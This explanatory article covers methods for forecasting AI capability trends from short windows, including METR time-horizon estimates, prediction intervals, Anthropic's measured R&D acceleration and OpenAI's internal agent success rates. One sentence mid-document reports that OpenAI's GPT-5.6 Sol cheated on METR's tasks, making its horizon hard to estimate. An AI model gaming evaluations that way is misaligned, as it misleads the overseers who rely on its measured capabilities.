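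The trend could either slow down or speed up. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, training models to take long sequences of actions may have given a one-time boost from easy improvements, which would be a reason to damp the forecast. Limits on computing power would also slow growth. But according to the paper, further training of this kind is more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it, and automated AI research should speed it up too.

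A forecaster could choose φ by checking which value worked best on earlier AI forecasts, but there are few to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, lists the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Until more such forecasts exist, a damped forecast is best treated as one scenario alongside the undamped one.

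### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval for a growth rate concerns the past. A forecast of a future score needs a prediction interval, which also includes the scatter of that score. For a straight line fitted to n models, the variance of the forecast error at date t* is:

Var = s² · (1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / S)

In this formula, s is the scatter and S is again the sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average. The 1 stands for the scatter of the new score, which more past data cannot remove. The term 1/n is the uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term is the uncertainty about its slope. It grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the window, because an error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended.

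The next example has eight models over one year, with a scatter of 0.4 estimated from those models. The fitted line grows eightfold per year and reaches 12 hours at the end of the window.

| Time after the end of the window | Forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 3.7 to 38 hours |
| 1 year | 96 hours | 14 to 640 hours |
| 2 years | 768 hours | 45 to 13,000 hours |

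Distant forecasts depend mostly on the growth rate. METR gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose horizon of 39 minutes was about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, the trend takes 4.8 years to get there. If the true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

The table assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate drifts as in the local linear trend, with a typical change of D over one year, the drift adds D² · H³ / 3 to the variance of a forecast H years ahead. With D = 0.5, the drift alone gives a standard error of 0.29 after one year, 0.82 after two and 1.5 after three.

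All these formulas assume that the chosen curve is right, so they measure only the uncertainty in its parameters. METR's forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon shows how much this assumption can matter. In the revised study, METR resampled tasks, runs and models, varied the statistical settings and added noise to the human times, which gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. When METR used only the 2024 and 2025 trend, half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027, before that interval begins. The interval also leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between METR's tasks and real work, which METR says account for most of its uncertainty.

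A forecaster can include some of this risk by giving several curves a probability. If curve k has probability p_k, forecast m_k and variance v_k, and m̄ is the average forecast weighted by those probabilities, then:

Var = Σ p_k · (v_k + (m_k − m̄)²)

Suppose one line doubles every seven months and another every four, and both are equally likely. After two years, their log forecasts differ by 1.78. If each line has a standard error of 0.5, the combined standard error is 1.02, so ignoring the second line would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. The probabilities are judgements, and the formula leaves out any curve nobody thought of. Testing each method on later models, as Epoch did with its expanding windows, can show which curves have predicted well so far, but not what will cause the next change.

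### Reporting a rate from a short window

Readers can judge a rate from a short window only if they see the observed change before the extrapolation. The steps below follow that order for the earlier comparison of two models on METR's enlarged suite.

1. **Give the raw change, and name the models and the version of the test.** The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 5.3.
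2. **Give the window and the number of models, and explain the choice of start date.** The change took nine months, and the calculation uses two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the leading model in METR's original study.
3. **Give an interval for the raw change, and list what it leaves out.** The 95% range is a factor of about 2.1 to 15. It assumes independent errors in the two scores and leaves out the scatter between models.
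4. **Repeat the estimate for other windows.** The doubling time was 113 days in this window, compared with 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 since 2023 and 88.6 since 2024.
5. **Annualise last, and convert the interval too.** The horizon grew at an annualised rate of about 9 times a year, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 37.

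## How have projections from short windows turned out?

METR's first study of time horizons, published in March 2025, gave two growth rates that can be checked against later models. Its main estimate, from all models since 2019, was a doubling every seven months. It also mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months, based on only six of the newest models.

### METR's two trends since March 2025

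The forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about one hour. If horizons double every D months, the forecast for a model released m months later is 2^(m/D) hours. The table uses a doubling time of seven months for the long window and four months, the middle of the range, for the short one.

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast with 7-month doubling | Forecast with 4-month doubling | METR's estimate | Task suite |
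|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours | Enlarged |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 13.4 | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | At least 16 hours | Enlarged |

The four-month forecast was closer every time, and the seven-month forecast was always too low. A change of test can't explain the first two results, because METR measured those models on the same suite as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The switch to an enlarged suite may have contributed to the last two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is almost the same on both suites, but METR found that GPT-5's was 55% higher on the enlarged one. Growth after Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks faster on the enlarged suite, which favours the four-month forecast.

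The Opus 4.6 result is also weaker evidence for the faster trend than the gap between the seven-month forecast of 3 hours and the estimate of 12 hours suggests. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours implies a standard error of 0.66 in the natural logarithm of the horizon. If the forecasts have a standard error of 0.4, because the starting value is uncertain and models scatter around any trend, the combined standard error is 0.77. The estimate is then 1.8 standard errors above the seven-month forecast and 0.7 above the four-month one. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a 12-hour result is 3.7 times as likely under the faster trend. METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes, which is very close to the four-month forecast. It is also closer to the seven-month forecast, so the result is only about twice as likely under the faster trend.

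The four comparisons are not independent. They all start from the same measurement, so if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 90 minutes, every forecast in the table is a third too low. Three of the four later models also come from Anthropic and probably share training methods. The short window's range was also so wide that later results could easily fall within it. Doubling times of five and three months give forecasts for Opus 4.6 of 5 and 14 hours.

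### A doubling every six weeks

A projection from an even shorter window turned out worse. Soon after METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026, Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, listed doubling times for four periods: 182.7 days for the whole series, 122.6 days since 2023, 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. The six-month figure implies growth of about 260 times a year. It was calculated using METR's original figure for Opus 4.6, which METR later corrected.

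Starting from the corrected 12 hours, a doubling every 45.5 days gives a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of June 2026. That month, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, although cheating made its horizon hard to estimate. An eightfold improvement since February is therefore very unlikely. A doubling every 122.6 days gives 27 hours, which is within the interval of 5 to 40 hours that METR's standard rule for cheating runs gives for Sol.

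### Was Mythos Preview the start of an acceleration?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's own capabilities index, the AECI, the new model represented about six months of progress. Anthropic had fitted a line through its earlier leading models that rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line.

Todd considered four explanations that spring, each with different consequences for later models:

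- The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up with its competitors. Growth would then return to the field's usual pace.
- Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. The gain would be real, but the company could not keep increasing computing power that quickly.
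- The model could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Growth on tests of long tasks would then keep speeding up.
- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was progressing three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. A rough calculation made him doubt the last. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd thought a factor of 1.6 was more realistic. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which does not grow just because researchers work faster, so he expected overall progress to be only about 1.2 times as fast.

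Todd also had an estimate that placed Mythos Preview on the trend of Epoch's index, and he suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming. The mix of tests does matter for Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares their scores in each field with their general scores and finds the pattern in its title in most generations. But a reader commented on Todd's article that the estimate for Epoch's index was converted from Anthropic's figures. The two indices had not measured the model independently, so their disagreement came from the conversion and the choice of trend line.

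Todd named several indicators to watch over the next three months. He expected the time horizon at 80% success to be about 6 hours if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, but METR's estimate in May was 3.1 hours. He also expected a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes that figure but is too wide to confirm it. Another indicator was whether the next big releases would be above trend on Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, was only about half a point above the trend line. Anthropic's revenue growth, also on his list, slowed sharply in the third quarter.

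The evidence on hacking skills was also mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. It cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which implies 5.9-fold growth a year instead of 2.8-fold. When the next models beat even the faster trend, the institute said it was too early to tell whether the trend had changed again.

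Other cyber tests gave less reason to expect another change. In *How good is Mythos?*, pointestimate reports that Mythos Preview's score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM-50 benchmark was almost exactly on a straight line through earlier models' log-odds. On CyberGym, which also had room for improvement, the model was only slightly ahead of a publicly available OpenAI model. A model can therefore look unusual on one test but not on another in the same field, and an analyst who follows only one test may mistake the effect of its particular mix of tasks for a change in the trend.

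### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report contains stronger evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the report, as quoted by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the company appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

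The plausible range around METR's overall judgement, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than this interval because it also reflects doubts about the data and about how well the index represents capability. Even the narrower interval allows very different forecasts. If time horizons had been growing eightfold a year and their log growth rate rose in proportion to the index, they would now be growing 52-fold a year, with a range from 23-fold to about 340-fold.

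The speed-up ratio depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the recent one. Infobae reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a quarter higher than its measured rate in those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.5. A company can also appear to speed up because it is catching up with the frontier. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by 14 points a year, and a company that is 5 points behind catches up within a year. Its index rises by 19 points that year, 1.4 times as fast as the frontier, although the frontier has not accelerated.

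A single jump could also produce much of the measured speed-up. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone fit a step change at Mythos Preview with the same growth rate before and after. Suppose a series rises by 13.6 points a year and makes one jump of 5.8 points in the middle of a one-year window. The jump adds 1.5 times its own size to the yearly slope of a line fitted to evenly spaced models:

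13.6 + 1.5 × 5.8 = 22.3 points a year

The measured rate is 1.6 times the old rate, although the growth rate never changed. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Once the jump was outside the window, the measured rate would return to the old rate.

Results from models that came after the jump can distinguish between the two explanations, so METR's access to unpublished results mattered. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR said these models raised its estimate above Anthropic's published 1.7, and thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos Preview no longer fits once they are included. However, they add only a few months to the series, and comparing them with older models is fair only if all models are dated the same way. Dating older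 models by their release and new ones by the end of their training would make recent growth look faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's two preferred explanations for the longer period. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but called that figure very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be partly right, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without increasing the computing power it uses for training any faster.

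Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In February 2026, the median researcher in one survey felt twice as productive with Opus 4.6. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies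 go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

The uncertainty matters because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of Anthropic's safety threshold, which is two years of progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company did not believe in August.

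### Slower growth on OpenAI's research tasks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published two weeks after METR's report, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI and Google have published how often their AI agents succeed at tasks that their own staff give them. Naam estimates from these data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting the models' index scores to METR's scale gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

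Part of this gap comes from the choice of comparison. A horizon 33 times as long as 16 minutes is almost 9 hours, which is extrapolated rather than measured by METR. Naam puts METR's last measured 80% horizon, for Mythos Preview, at 4 hours, and METR's estimate in May was 3.1 hours. With these figures, the gap at OpenAI is 12- to 15-fold, although OpenAI's October models were newer than Mythos Preview.

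The two scales also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

A constant gap of this kind does not affect the growth rate, so Naam's more important claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two groups of tasks, which allow a rough check over a longer period. If we place each group at the middle of its range on a log scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), we can draw METR's success curve through the two rates for each month.

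| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. At 80%, it would take about 19 months to double. The curve's slope β fell from 1.0 to 0.66, so long tasks gained much more than short ones. The 80% horizons are far below the two groups' range and depend heavily on the assumed curve. Their agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, because he adjusted the data first. Still, the calculation shows how the same results can produce slow growth at 80% success and fast growth at 50%.

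Impossible tasks and broken tools alone would not explain the slow growth. If 15% of tasks always fail and β is 1, an agent needs 94% success on the rest to reach 80% overall. This reduces its 80% horizon from a quarter of its underlying 50% horizon to a sixteenth, but the 80% horizon still doubles just as often. Its growth would slow only if the share of impossible tasks rose or the mix of tasks changed in some other way.

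The mix of tasks may well be changing at OpenAI, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder or less clearly defined work. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegate more of the last kind of work, overall success can stagnate even while agents improve at every kind.

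METR's series therefore measures how models improve on a fixed set of clear tasks, while OpenAI's measures how often they succeed at the work people currently give them. OpenAI's data are more relevant for forecasting the effect of AI on research, provided that the task mix and scoring are comparable from month to month. But Naam's comparison covers only four months, and OpenAI had updated its method since September, so his growth rate needs as much caution as one that shows a four-month surge.

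METR's newest results support part of his criticism. Newsroom America reports that models did not match humans at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

### Forecasts with known results

Several forecasters expected too little progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts about AI, the median forecast for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR's estimate had already reached 3.1 hours in May. The forecast will be right only if the horizon grows by no more than about 10% in the rest of the year. Even the old seven-month doubling time would take it to about 7 hours. The 80% horizon is currently easier to measure than the 50% horizon, because METR has many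 more tasks of around three hours than of 16 hours or more.

Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were also low. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In November, METR considered 1.3 the lowest plausible figure. Todd's estimate of 1.2 was for the spring, so it could have been right then even if METR is right about October.

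The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction on task length. In the chart that Naam describes, by late 2026 AI models complete software tasks that take people months. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, it would reach about 10 hours by November. Reaching two working months would take another five doublings, or 20 months at that pace. METR's newer tasks may change this estimate, but the change would have to be very large to match the scenario's chart.

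However, thezvi considers a twofold speed-up in research to be several months ahead of the same scenario. Progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind on the other because the scenario linked long tasks to faster research, while most of AI's contribution at Anthropic has so far come from assisting human researchers. A single verdict on the scenario's pace would hide this difference and would depend on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

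### How many tests is that?

The period from March 2025 to November 2026 is long enough for only one non-overlapping test of a one-year forecast. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win five independent tests in a row about 3% of the time. At one test a year, five tests would take five years. Six-month forecasts allow twice as many tests, but the projected trends differ less over six months, so more of the results depend on measurement error.

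The successes of the faster rates also share a cause. Epoch AI found that three of its four capability measures sped up in 2024. METR's short window began around that change, while its long window averaged the old and new rates. The short window's success is therefore one example of a real change that lasted. Estimating how often a short window shows a change that isn't there would require many periods of steady growth. Akimov's six-week doubling time is probably one such false alarm, but counting published cases would not give a fair estimate either, because people are more likely to publish a striking rate than an ordinary one. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, steady growth produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Those simulations are still better evidence about this error than the forecasting record.
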